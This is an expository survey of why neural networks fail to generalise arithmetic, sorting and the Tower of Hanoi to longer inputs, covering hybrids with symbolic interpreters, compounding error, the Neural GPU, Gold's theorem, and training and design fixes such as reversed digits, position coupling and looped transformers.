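# Neural networks that hand exact operations to a symbolic interpreter, and how they perform on larger inputs than they were trained on

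## What it means to generalise to larger inputs

A neural network that has learned to add numbers of up to 5 digits usually gets 50-digit sums wrong. The school method of adding each column from right to left, carrying when necessary, is the same at both lengths. Researchers call the missing ability *length generalisation*, or being correct on inputs longer or larger than any in the training data.

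One remedy is to move the arithmetic out of the network. In a *hybrid*, a neural network chooses each step and a *symbolic interpreter* carries it out. A symbolic interpreter is a program that follows written instructions exactly, such as the one that runs Python code.

Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025), in *To Infinity and Beyond*, trained several kinds of network to add numbers of up to 5 digits and tested them on numbers of up to 1,000 digits. All the networks could issue commands that fetched single digits from an outside memory. Two of them added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. Transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, had the same commands and training examples but failed to extrapolate. When the researchers removed the commands or allowed only one call to them, the networks generalised little or not at all to longer numbers.

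### Networks, tokens and memory

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values called parameters. Training runs the function on examples and adjusts the parameters to bring its outputs closer to the correct ones. The *training distribution* is the procedure that generates those examples. For addition, Malach and colleagues chose the length of each number at random from 1 to 5 digits, then chose its digits at random. This procedure can produce about ten billion different pairs of numbers but never a pair of 50-digit numbers, so training never corrects the network's outputs for such pairs.

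Networks that process text receive it as *tokens*, which are short chunks such as a word, part of a word or a single digit. They produce output one token at a time, adding each new token to the input for the next.

The main designs differ in how they store what came before. A *transformer* keeps a record of every earlier token and, for each new token, computes how much weight to give each of them. Its memory grows with the length of the text, and its total computation grows with the square of the length. A *recurrent network*, such as the LSTM or GRU, instead keeps a fixed-size block of numbers and updates it at every token. A *state space model*, such as Mamba, also has a fixed-size memory. These two designs need less computation on long texts, but a fixed-size memory can't hold an input of unlimited length, which is why an outside memory matters so much to them. The two networks that reached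 1,000 digits were Mamba and an LSTM.

An interpreter has no training distribution. Python adds 5-digit and 5,000-digit integers by the same rules, and only time and storage limit it.

### Building a fair test

The usual score is *exact-match accuracy*, the share of test cases in which the whole answer is right. Scoring digit by digit gives much higher numbers. If a network gets each digit of a 50-digit answer right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right about 8% of the time. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that 95% accuracy on a task with exact answers is evidence that the network has not learned the rule at all. That goes too far for a network that makes random errors, but it is fair for one whose errors all fall on the long inputs.

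Small scoring choices can affect results. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) counts an answer as correct only if every token is correct, including the one that marks the end. The addition tests in *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) use *teacher forcing*, in which the evaluator supplies the correct earlier digits of the answer at each step in place of the network's own, so a wrong digit doesn't affect later ones. This can raise digit-by-digit scores, but whole-answer scores stay the same because the network sees the same digits with or without teacher forcing until its first error.

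Studies also differ in which lengths they test. A common approach is to use multiples of the training length. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026), for example, tests at 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5 times that length. The looped-transformer study above instead uses a fixed grid, training on lengths below 20 and testing from 20 to 60 in steps of 5. Sometimes models fail at lengths much closer to the training range. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), existing language models were fine-tuned on 50,000 sums, and their accuracy dropped sharply between one and four digits past the longest training length.

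Malach and colleagues give a formal definition that is far stricter than any of these tests. A training method achieves length generalisation if, for any tolerated error rate ε and any small probability δ, there is a size n₀ and a number of examples such that training on sizes up to n₀ produces, with probability at least 1 − δ, a network whose error is at most ε at *every* size from n₀ upwards. Experiments cannot check every size, so they test only up to some maximum.

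Random test cases also miss the hard ones. In a sum of random numbers, a column passes an incoming carry along only if its two digits add up to nine, which happens one time in ten. The chance that a carry survives ten more columns is therefore about one in ten billion. A network that handles only short carries could score perfectly on random sums and still fail on 99999 + 1. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) also test on *structured inputs*, which have regular patterns that random sampling rarely produces. They do this because the Neural GPU, a 2015 network, did very well on long random binary sums but failed on patterned ones. They report one length at which a network passes ten random pairs and another, never larger, at which it also passes every pair of numbers that each repeat a single digit. Ten random pairs is also a small sample, since a network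 that is right nine times in ten would pass all ten about 35% of the time.

Results also depend on luck, because training starts from random parameter values, fixed by a number called the *seed*. Two runs that differ only in the seed can generalise very differently. Malach and colleagues found this on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, described below, where they tried ten seeds for some networks and three for others and reported the best. Mamba's 49% accuracy on 12 disks, after training on up to 8, is therefore a best case, and a typical run may do worse. The protocol in *Recurrent Looped Transformer* is more careful. The researchers use the same test sets for every model, score each seed separately before averaging, and choose which saved version of a network to test by its performance on inputs of familiar length, without using the long-input results.

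Even a test with all these precautions can't prove that a network is correct, which requires a proof about the procedure itself. Papazov and colleagues built small wrong procedures for binary addition and multiplication that match every correct *execution trace*, a step-by-step record of the operations a correct procedure performs on one input, up to the training length of 3 digits for addition and 5 for multiplication. On longer inputs, the wrong procedures stop too early. They need 14 internal states for addition and 38 for multiplication, compared with 11 and 32 for the right ones, so a wrong procedure can be only slightly more complicated than the right one. Papazov and colleagues also prove that no general method can take two such procedures and return a length at which it is safe to stop testing. Any such method would solve the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary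 program ever stops, which is known to be impossible.

### When the training sizes are unknown

None of this works cleanly for large pretrained language models, because they were trained on vast amounts of text and outsiders can't say what the longest sum in it was. Researchers instead increase the problem size and see where accuracy falls. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 this way, using about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, including addition, list reversal and multiplication.

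The difficulty at which models fail changes with each generation. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 Pro stayed reliable up to the fifth or sixth level of difficulty on most of nine tasks, whereas the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically failed between the first and third levels on tasks with many constraints or planning steps. Such results reflect both a model's reliability and its familiarity with the problem. A model may do well on large versions of a puzzle that is common on the web partly because it saw those sizes in training.

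### Errors that compound

A system that gets nearly every step right can still fail often on long tasks. If a task needs N steps, all of which must be correct, and each is correct with probability q independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability q^N. The fall in this probability as N grows is called *compounding error*.

If a system gets each step right independently with probability q = 0.999, it completes a 100-step task without error about 90% of the time and a 1,000-step task about 37% of the time. At 10,000 steps, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. To complete a million steps without error half the time, the system would need an error rate of about one in 1.4 million steps.

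Treating errors at different steps as independent is a simplification. Raju and Netrapalli tried a formula of this kind on their data and found that it fits poorly because the errors are correlated. In the formula they prefer, accuracy stays near 100% for short tasks and then declines as a power of the length, which in the long run is slower than q^N. So q^N is best used as an order-of-magnitude guide.

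In the formula, a small increase in q allows a very large increase in N, and q can be raised without a better network. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a separate language model call for each step of a task and sampled answers until one led every rival by k votes. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the vote picks the right one with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). At p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote picks a wrong answer about once in 100 million steps. With this kind of voting and a rule that discarded badly formatted answers, their system finished a task of more than a million steps without an error. The other way to raise q is to give the step to an interpreter, for which q is 1 for practical purposes.

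### The Tower of Hanoi

Meyerson and colleagues used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that recurs throughout this literature. It has three pegs and N disks, stacked on one peg in order of size with the largest at the bottom. The player must transfer the whole stack to another peg. Each move lifts the uppermost disk of one stack and puts it on a different peg, and no disk may ever rest on one smaller than itself.

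The Tower of Hanoi with N disks can be solved by moving the top N − 1 disks to the spare peg, moving the largest disk to the target, and then moving the N − 1 disks on top of it. The number of moves is T(N) = 2T(N − 1) + 1 with T(1) = 1, so T(N) = 2^N − 1, which is the minimum possible. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so if errors compound across moves, it roughly squares the probability of success.

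| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error at 0.999 per move |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | effectively zero |

A steady error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse when the horizontal axis counts disks.

The Tower of Hanoi is useful because it clearly separates knowing a procedure from carrying it out. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long intermediate steps (a *chain of thought*) before they answer. Accuracy began to collapse at around 7 or 8 disks. The researchers then put the algorithm in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, and accuracy collapsed at about the same point. Raju and Netrapalli got a similar result with a simpler procedure, in which the move number is written in binary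 and the position of its last 1 gives the disk to move. They also shuffled the disk labels to rule out solutions memorised from the web.

The two teams disagree about what this means. Shojaee and colleagues see a limit on the models' ability to follow logical steps. Raju and Netrapalli see small random errors accumulating, since their formula fits the curve even when the prompt leaves nothing to work out. Some critics blamed the caps on how much text a model can produce. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move tends to come early, around move 40 of 255 with 8 disks, and they dropped sizes above 12 disks. They also observed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12, which is hard to reconcile with a constant error rate.

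Both sides of the dispute accept that having the right algorithm isn't enough to execute it a thousand times over, and for hybrids this matters more than the dispute itself. Raju and Netrapalli note that language models can easily write code that solves these tasks. Shojaee and colleagues ruled out such tools because they wanted to measure reasoning and already had the answers, but someone who needs the answers has no reason to do the same.

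### Four ways to divide the labour

Hybrids differ in what the network hands over, and so in how many decisions it still has to get right as the input grows.

In the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, which Scott Reed and Nando de Freitas introduced in 2015, a recurrent network learns from execution traces to **call exact subprograms**. The network is the *controller*, the neural part that chooses the next exact operation. At each step it picks a subprogram from a library, supplies the arguments, and signals whether to return to the caller.

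A network can also control an external memory. The controllers of Malach and colleagues could create a pointer, move it one token left or right, and read the token it points to. The operations a network can call, and what each returns, are its *interface*. The controllers' success depended on *interactive* tool use, in which the network makes as many calls as the task needs, each informed by the last result. *Single-turn* use allows only one call before the answer, which is not enough for a network with a fixed memory.

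In both designs the number of decisions grows with the input, so errors still compound. But each decision can depend on very little information, such as a digit from each number and a carry. The controller then gets the same kind of input at column 5,000 as at column 5, so a rule that covers the few possible cases works at any length.

In other systems, the network only **supplies symbols to a fixed program**. The research group DebugML gives the example of adding handwritten digits: a network identifies the digits, and a one-line Python function adds them. The addition is always correct, so any error comes from misreading the images. At 99% accuracy per image, the network reads all 100 images in a pair of 50-digit numbers correctly about 37% of the time.

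Finally, a language model can **write the program** and leave the interpreter to run it. In *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, a survey of methods that learn programs from data, Chaudhuri points out that a loop over data of any length generalises by construction. The same code adds two 5-digit numbers or two 50-digit numbers, so the number of decisions the model makes in writing it doesn't grow with the input. The model can still write the wrong program, or miscopy a digit when passing the numbers to it.

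## Why networks trained on examples fail on longer inputs

A network that adds almost perfectly at the lengths it was trained on can do no better than guessing when the numbers are a few digits longer. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* describes this failure as sudden rather than gradual. The network may read digits from the wrong positions, have too few layers or too little memory for a longer computation, or have learned a rule that works only on short inputs. One network can have all of these faults, and a single accuracy score doesn't show which ones caused the failure.

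### A long carry worked by hand

The sum 99999 + 1 makes the difficulty concrete. The school method gives:

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 9 + 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tens | 9 + 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 + 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | 9 + 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten thousands | 9 + 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundred thousands | 0 + 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a network adding 99999 and 1 drops the carry out of the units column. The tens column becomes 9 + 0 = 9 with nothing to carry, and so does every column to its left. The network answers 99990 instead of 100000, so one mistake makes five of the six digits wrong, counting the missing 1 at the front.

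Changing the last digit of an input can change every digit of a sum. For example, 99998 + 1 is 99999, but 99999 + 1 is 100000. Language models usually write the leftmost digit first, so they have to account for the units column before they write anything.

Few carries in random sums travel far, so a network rarely has to look many columns to the right. One column is enough to determine the incoming carry 90% of the time, and two columns are enough 99% of the time.

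### Digits in unfamiliar positions

To add two numbers, a network has to combine digits with the same place value. In 12345+67890, the two units digits are six characters apart. In a sum of two 50-digit numbers, they are 51 apart. A transformer finds the right digit by weighing earlier tokens by their content and position. Content doesn't help much, since the same digit can appear many times in a long number, so the network depends on position. Training on numbers of up to 5 digits never adjusts the network for a distance of 51.

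*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) isolated this fault in a tiny one-layer transformer (OOD means "out of distribution", or outside what the training data covers). Shintani trained the network on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written with padding zeros, as in 49+07=056. These sums include all 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry, so no digit rule was missing from the training data. The network got 92% of them right. When Shintani wrote the same sums with one more padding zero, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08%, although only the positions of the digits had changed.

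Three variants with position schemes designed for arithmetic, including a simplified form of position coupling (which gives digits of equal place value the same position label), also scored close to zero on the new layout. Training on both layouts raised accuracy on the new one to 44% but lowered it to 59% on the original.

Sorting is easier in this respect, because the next number to write is the smallest one larger than the number just written, wherever it stands in the list. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues could therefore leave position information out of their sorting networks in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026). They consider this necessary, because a network that encodes absolute positions has no trained values for positions beyond the training length. The same solution doesn't work for addition. When Shintani removed position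 information, the network got only 9% of even the 2-digit sums right.

Tokenisation adds to the problem in large language models. *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, a survey by Ni (2026), lists tokenisation and position encoding among four structural causes of number errors. Llama 3, for example, splits numbers into groups of up to three digits. If the grouping starts from the left, 1234 becomes 123 and 4, while 56789 becomes 567 and 89, so the first token counts tens in one number and hundreds in the other.

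### A fixed number of layers

Each layer of a transformer lets every token gather information from the others once. A network with 12 layers does this 12 times, whatever the length of the input. Adding 99999 + 1 by the school method takes six steps, which must be done in order, and the same sum with a thousand nines takes 1,001. A 12-layer network that moved the carry one column per layer would run out of layers on the longer sum.

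Addition can also be done in parallel. To find the carry into a column, one can look right for the nearest column whose digits don't add up to nine and check whether its sum is ten or more. This can be done for every column at once, so the number of sequential steps doesn't have to grow with the number of digits. Sorting also has a parallel method, and Gatmiry and colleagues note that a single-layer transformer can in theory sort if its internal vectors are large enough. Fixed depth therefore rules out the school method on long inputs, but not addition or sorting in general.

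Training often fails to find the parallel methods. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) compares seven theories of what transformers can do and identifies several tasks that appear hard to learn even though transformers can express a solution. These include parity, which asks whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s, and checking that brackets balance at any depth of nesting. Large pretrained models succeed on some tasks that small transformers fail, and fail on some that small transformers can do, so results from small transformers are only weak evidence about large ones.

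Long carries are costly to learn even when the test numbers are no longer than the training ones. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained transformers on one step of the Collatz map, which halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. Whether a carry can travel depends on the number base:

- In base 6, three times any digit leaves a remainder of 0 or 3 when divided by 6. The incoming carry is at most 2, so it never tips the total past the next multiple of 6, and the outgoing carry depends only on the digit itself.
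- In base 8, the digits 2 and 5 pass on a different carry depending on the one they receive. A run of these digits can link the last column to the first.

The transformers needed about 410 different training numbers in base 6 to reach 90% accuracy on new numbers, and about 6,200 in base 8. Length can't explain the difference, because the same numbers have more digits in base 6. When 5n + 1 replaced 3n + 1, the easy bases became those divisible by 5, as the carry explanation predicts. Networks with slightly too little data in bases 8 and 16 also became less accurate on odd numbers as the longest run of carry-sensitive digits grew. With enough training numbers, the networks reached full accuracy in every base. All the test numbers came from the same range as the training numbers, so the experiment measures how much data networks need to learn carries but doesn't test them on longer inputs.

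A network can also fail on longer inputs because it does too little computation. The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² digit multiplications. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) point out in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* that a network can't solve a task of this kind if its computation grows only in proportion to the input length, as it does in a recurrent network.

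### A fixed-size memory

A recurrent network takes more steps on longer inputs, but its memory stays the same size. A pair of 50-digit numbers contains about 332 bits of information, and a pair of 1,000-digit numbers about 6,600 bits. A memory of 64 values of 32 bits each holds at most 2,048 bits, so it can't store two numbers of more than about 308 digits each.

How much memory a network needs on longer inputs depends on the task and on the order in which the input arrives. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, note that binary addition is easy when the two numbers come side by side, lowest digits first. A machine that remembers only the carry can then add numbers of any length. If the first number arrives in full before the second, the machine has to store it. Sorting a string of bits only requires counting the zeros, and a count up to n fits in about log₂ n bits,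 whereas sorting a list of distinct numbers requires remembering which ones were in it.

Kaiser and Sutskever trained three networks on binary sums of up to 20 bits, with one number written after the other. One was an LSTM with attention, which lets it look back at the whole input. The second was a stack RNN, a recurrent network with an extra memory that can grow. The third was their own design, the Neural GPU. Exact-match accuracy was:

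| Bits per number | LSTM with attention | Stack RNN | Neural GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 0% | 88% | 100% |
| 200 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The LSTM with attention failed first, even though attention removes the need to fit the input into a fixed-size memory, so lifting the memory limit isn't enough on its own. The table also favors the networks, since the stack RNN's figures come from the best of 729 runs.

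### Rules that only fit short inputs

Any rule that gives the right answers on the training inputs can survive training, including one that breaks on longer inputs.

A rule for addition might look at most three columns to the right for a carry and treat the carry as zero if each of them adds up to nine. It would give 90000 for 99999 + 1. On random 5-digit sums this rule is wrong less than once in a thousand, so training on them does little to correct it. On random 1,000-digit sums it is wrong more than a third of the time, because there are many more places where three columns in a row can each add up to nine.

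Gatmiry and colleagues found a rule with the same weakness in networks that sort. They trained two-layer transformers on lists of 16 different whole numbers, drawn from 1 up to a fixed maximum, until every network sorted such lists perfectly. When they removed the second attention layer, some networks still sorted perfectly, while the others' accuracy fell to about zero. Networks that differed only in their starting values had therefore learned two different methods. On longer lists, the networks that used both layers still sorted almost perfectly, but those that used only one failed.

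Longer lists are harder for a one-layer network to sort because the numbers are closer together. In a sorted list drawn from the range 1 to 512, neighbours are about 30 apart on average if there are 16 numbers, and about 2 apart if there are 256. A one-layer network spreads its attention over an average of about 3.6 candidates for the next number, and later parts of the network choose among them. This works when the candidates are far apart. Networks that use both layers concentrate on about 1.5 candidates. Their first layer seems to supply an upper limit for the next number, and the second then searches only between the current number and that limit. At typical gaps, the second layer puts most weight on the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

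The one-layer networks also failed on short lists of consecutive numbers, such as 7, 5, 8, 6. They had the same fault at the training length, but random lists of 16 numbers almost never exposed it. The same researchers found that one-layer solutions generalised better when the network only had to find the smallest number in a list, so the simpler method does not always generalise worse.

Shintani's small transformer learned a shortcut of a different kind. In sums of two 2-digit numbers, the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1, so it only signals whether a carry arrived. After training on the 3-digit layout, the network still treated the hundreds digit this way on real 3-digit sums, and it got under 1% of them right. Shintani then worked through the faults one by one:

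- **The hundreds digit.** Extra examples aimed at this digit stopped the network from favouring the carry signal over the true digit. The same amount of extra data without the targeted content didn't. Accuracy still rose only to between 2.5% and 4.5%, depending on the type of sum.
- **Joining the parts.** The network now often got the top two digits right and the lower two wrong. Examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper ones raised accuracy to between 54% and 70%, compared with 31% to 42% for a control.
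- **The tens digit.** In a slightly larger network, 95–97% of the remaining errors in answers with correct top digits were in the tens digit alone. It tended to be too low when no carry left the tens column and too high when one did. A last set of targeted examples raised accuracy on the hardest sums, those that carry into the thousands, from 66% to 82%.

Each improvement required new examples that targeted a known error, and the numbers were only one digit longer than the original ones. These results are not evidence that the network would have handled 4-digit numbers without more such examples. The staged order may also be specific to small networks, since Shintani tested only networks with one or two layers.

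### The Neural GPU

The Neural GPU removes two of the causes, fixed depth and fixed memory. It writes an input of length n into a grid of number vectors with n rows, then applies the same small set of operations to every cell and its neighbours in each of n rounds. The number of steps and the memory therefore grow with the input, while the number of parameters stays at about 30,000. If the network still fails on longer inputs, the failure must have another cause.

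Kaiser and Sutskever trained the Neural GPU on binary numbers of up to 20 bits and found no errors when it added or multiplied random 2,000-bit numbers, 100 times the training length. It also copied, reversed and sorted strings of bits far longer than any in training. These results came from the best of 729 training runs with different settings and random seeds, and usually only a few of the 729 networks worked at 2,000 bits. *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (2017) presents a modified version, and every trained network of that version handled inputs 100 times longer than those in training with under 1% error.

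Price and colleagues then tried inputs with patterns. In a random binary sum, the chance that a carry travels k places is 2^−k, so random training and test data rarely include a carry of more than 20 places. The networks typically failed on carries longer than that. In decimal, where long carries are rarer, most became unreliable after about 6 places. Adding long carries to the training data helped only up to the length of the training numbers. Networks trained on 20-digit numbers with 20-place carries usually handled carries of that length but failed on 30-place carries.

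One multiplication network made errors on fewer than 1% of random 100-digit products and correctly gave 2 × 2 = 4. When Price and colleagues put 99 zeros in front of each 2, it produced a long string of stray digits. It failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits padded this way. Networks trained with different random seeds failed on different pairs, so combining several of them fixes this error, but all of them failed on long carries.

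The length of carry a network could handle depended heavily on its random seed. Price and colleagues trained the same decimal addition network with 1,121 seeds and measured the carry length at which each one began to fail more than half the time. For 94% of the networks, that length was between 7 and 9 places. About 5% reached at least 33 places, 1% reached at least 52, and the best reached 112. The researchers estimated that finding a network that could handle 1,000 places would take about 200 million attempts.

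*Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025) reports that the Neural GPU can add and multiply random binary numbers of up to at least 2,000 digits. On structured inputs, its limit is at most 20 digits for addition and 8 for multiplication. Although the network had enough steps and memory, it learned a rule that works on common cases and fails on rare ones.

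The position of the digits also affected learning. Price and colleagues found that small Neural GPUs learned addition most often when the two numbers were stacked in columns, and least often when one followed the other without padding. Aligning the numbers made multiplication harder to learn, probably because every digit of one number has to be multiplied by every digit of the other, and no single alignment brings all the pairs together.

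### What happens inside a language model that adds

Researchers have begun to look for such rules directly by examining the values inside a model as it calculates. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer language model, on 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers. The values in its last layer form ten clusters, one for each digit the model might write next. Each cluster divides according to the incoming carry, which can be 0, 1 or 2. Wrong answers mostly fall in the thin regions between clusters and tend to be off by one.

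Wen and colleagues explain this by proposing that the model doesn't work out the carry as a whole number. It estimates a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down, so Φ = 1.51 means a carry of 1. If the model's estimate of Φ is noisy, it will sometimes fall on the wrong side of a whole number, and the written digit will be one too high or one too low. Errors should then be common when Φ is near a whole number and rare in between, which is what the researchers observed.

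The formula also shows why 99999 + 1 is so hard. For the first digit of the answer, the columns to the right add up to 9, 9, 9, 9 and 10, so Φ is exactly 1 and the carry is 1. For 99998 + 1, Φ is 0.99999 and the carry is 0. Distinguishing the two cases requires a precision of one part in 100,000, and each extra digit requires ten times more precision. With any fixed amount of noise, the method therefore fails on a long enough run of nines. Wen and colleagues worked mainly with 10-digit numbers, so this is an extrapolation from their formula. But it is consistent with how the Neural GPU failed, and a method like this would look nearly perfect on random sums.

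They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read information from the model's internal values. The probes could often recover the correct digit when the model had written a wrong one, and a check based on them corrected many errors. But Gomezjurado Gonzalez found that probes could read some facts about a number, such as its remainder when divided by 8 in base 8, just as well from an untrained network as from a trained one, because the last input digits already contain the answer. Only features that combine several digits distinguished the two networks. The carry potential is such a feature, which makes the result of Wen and colleagues more convincing than a probe result alone would be.

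*All for One* (2025) reports that language models do mental arithmetic at the last token of the problem, using information passed from other tokens. If this also holds for long sums, the model has to work through the whole chain of carries in the layers that remain after that information arrives. Writing out the working partly eases this limit, because each new token gives the model another pass through all its layers.

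### Gold's theorem

These failures all concern particular networks, but a theorem that E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 limits every learning method, including better networks and networks trained on more examples.

In Gold's setting, a learner sees input-output pairs from an unknown function, one at a time, and every possible input eventually appears. After each pair, the learner guesses a program that computes the function. It succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct program and never changes it. Gold proved that no single algorithm succeeds for every function that a program can compute on all inputs.

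The proof constructs a function that defeats any given learner:

1. Show the learner a few pairs and note its guess.
2. Two simple functions agree with everything so far. One gives 0 for all the remaining inputs, and the other gives 1.
3. A successful learner would have to end with a different program for each of the two. In at least one case, then, it must drop its current guess after finitely many more pairs.
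4. Try both continuations until one makes the learner change its guess, keep those pairs, and return to step 2.

Repeating these steps forever defines a function. Each step is mechanical, so the function is computable, yet the learner never stops changing its guess.

The theorem rules out a single learner for all computable functions, but not a learner for any one of them. For example, a learner that always names a program for addition is right about addition from the start. Papazov and Flammarion's *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) shows that large and useful classes of functions can also be learned. If the learner knows a limit on how running time grows with the input, for instance that it is polynomial, it can learn every function computable within that limit from input-output pairs. It tries programs in order of size and names the smallest one that gives all the observed outputs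 in time. Addition, multiplication and sorting all belong to such a class. However, the search can take a great deal of computation, because the number of programs to try grows faster than exponentially with the size of the right one.

Gold's theorem doesn't explain why a transformer fails at 50 digits. In one way, Gold's learner has an easier task than the transformer, since it eventually sees inputs of every length. Infinitely many functions agree with addition up to 5 digits and differ from it afterwards, so no number of examples of up to 5 digits can rule them out. The function the network learns depends on its design, its training and its random seed.

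The theorem matters for anyone who wants one method that can learn any algorithm. Papazov and colleagues cite it as a reason to train on execution traces instead of on answers alone. Papazov and Flammarion prove that traces of what a procedure reads, writes and does next are enough, in Gold's sense, to learn every computable function. They also prove that no algorithm can do this for all procedures if the total amount of trace data grows only polynomially with the size of the procedure.

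## How far better training and design extend a network's range

No method can learn every algorithm, but long addition doesn't require one that can. Several fixes for the faults described above keep all the arithmetic inside the network. Most let it handle inputs a few times longer than those it was trained on, and two recent designs handle inputs hundreds or thousands of times longer. A hybrid has to outperform these networks to justify its extra parts.

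### Rewriting the sum

The simplest remedy changes only the text, writing every number with its units digit first. This turns 99999 + 1 = 100000 into 99999 + 1 = 000001, so the network no longer has to work out a whole chain of carries before writing the first digit. It can also infer each carry instead of remembering it. For example, if the previous column held 9 and 0 and the network wrote 0 under them, a carry must have come in, so another must go out. At any length, each new digit depends only on two columns and the digit just written.

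The network still has to find those columns. An *index hint* is a label placed before each digit to mark its place value. With reversed digits and hints, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a2b4 + a9b3 = a1b8. The network can then find the tens digits by matching the letter b, however far apart they are.

*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) combines both changes with FIRE, a position encoding that applies a learned formula to the positions of two tokens. After training on sums of up to 40 digits, the best networks got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. Without the hints, networks trained on up to 10 digits failed on slightly longer sums with every position encoding, even in the best of five runs.

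In one study, ten networks trained on sums of up to 40 digits, using two sets of starting values and five random seeds for the data, varied widely in accuracy on longer sums. When a network did work on longer sums, more than 90% of its errors were a single wrong digit. Someone who trains one such network can't tell how far its range extends without testing it on long sums. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) cites published gains from length 50 to 150 and from 40 to 500, but adds that performance "inevitably degrades at long enough lengths".

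### Giving matching digits the same position

*Position Coupling* (2024) extends the range further by changing how the network numbers its tokens. Digits of equal place value, in both inputs and the answer, receive the same position number, however far apart they are in the text.

Two training choices support this. The researchers drew the number of digits evenly from the allowed range, so long numbers were as common as short ones. They also started the position numbering at a random point, so training included large position numbers although no training sum was long enough to need them. Small transformers trained on sums of up to 30 digits stayed above 95% exact-match accuracy on sums of up to 200 digits, 6.7 times the training length. The test stops at 200 digits because the researchers had set the range of position numbers for operands of at most that length.

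But lining up the columns is a large part of the school method, and here a person does it for the network. This is harder when nobody knows in advance which tokens belong together. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) includes a task in which the matching positions depend on the input, so the network has to predict the position numbers as well as the answer. Even on addition, Shintani's tiny network still failed on the extra padding zero when it used a simplified form of coupling.

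Ni points out that reversed digits and special digit positions rarely help existing large models, because they must be used from the start of training. For those models, Ni finds that the most consistent remedies are extra training on varied numerical examples and help at the time of use, such as having the model write out its working.

### Written working and looped layers

A chain of thought gives the network more computation on longer inputs. Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, measured how much this helps. Their task is a set of linked formulas, such as x₂₃ = x₇ + x₄₂, computed modulo 23 (keeping only the remainder after division by 23). The transformer has to find the value of every variable, and its answer counts as wrong if any value is wrong.

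Transformers that were trained on problems with up to 32 variables and wrote out each step were nearly perfect in that range, still worked at about 40 variables, and deteriorated quickly beyond that. The researchers had searched over depth, width and position encoding to find the best version.

Their own design reached 128 variables with near-perfect accuracy. It applies the same block of layers again and again, with the number of rounds growing in proportion to the longest chain of dependent formulas. Three further features matter:

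- During training, each round has a target, which is the correct value of every variable that the network could have worked out by then.
- After each round, the network's internal values snap to a fixed set of symbols, and the next round starts from those symbols.
- The researchers corrupted some intermediate values on purpose, so that the network learned to repair mistakes.

Without the rounding, accuracy slowly declined on larger problems, which Altabaa and colleagues attribute to small errors that build up over iterations. The rounding is a step towards symbolic computation inside a neural network. However, creating the training targets requires someone who already knows the algorithm.

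Written working also makes a network harder to verify. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, proves that if each step can read all the earlier ones, no finite set of tests can guarantee correctness at every length. The proof builds a network with a correct table of steps and one faulty attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens. The head favours a wrong answer more strongly as the text gets longer. For any set of tests, it can be tuned to cause errors only on texts longer than all of them. Real models needn't contain such a head, but passing the tests can't rule one out.

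### Which algorithms a transformer can extend

In experiments, some tasks extend to longer inputs more easily than others. For example, transformers can learn to copy strings longer than those in training if no token repeats, but they fail if tokens do repeat. The network can copy a string by finding the token it has just written in the input and writing the one after it, but a repeated token matches several places in the input.

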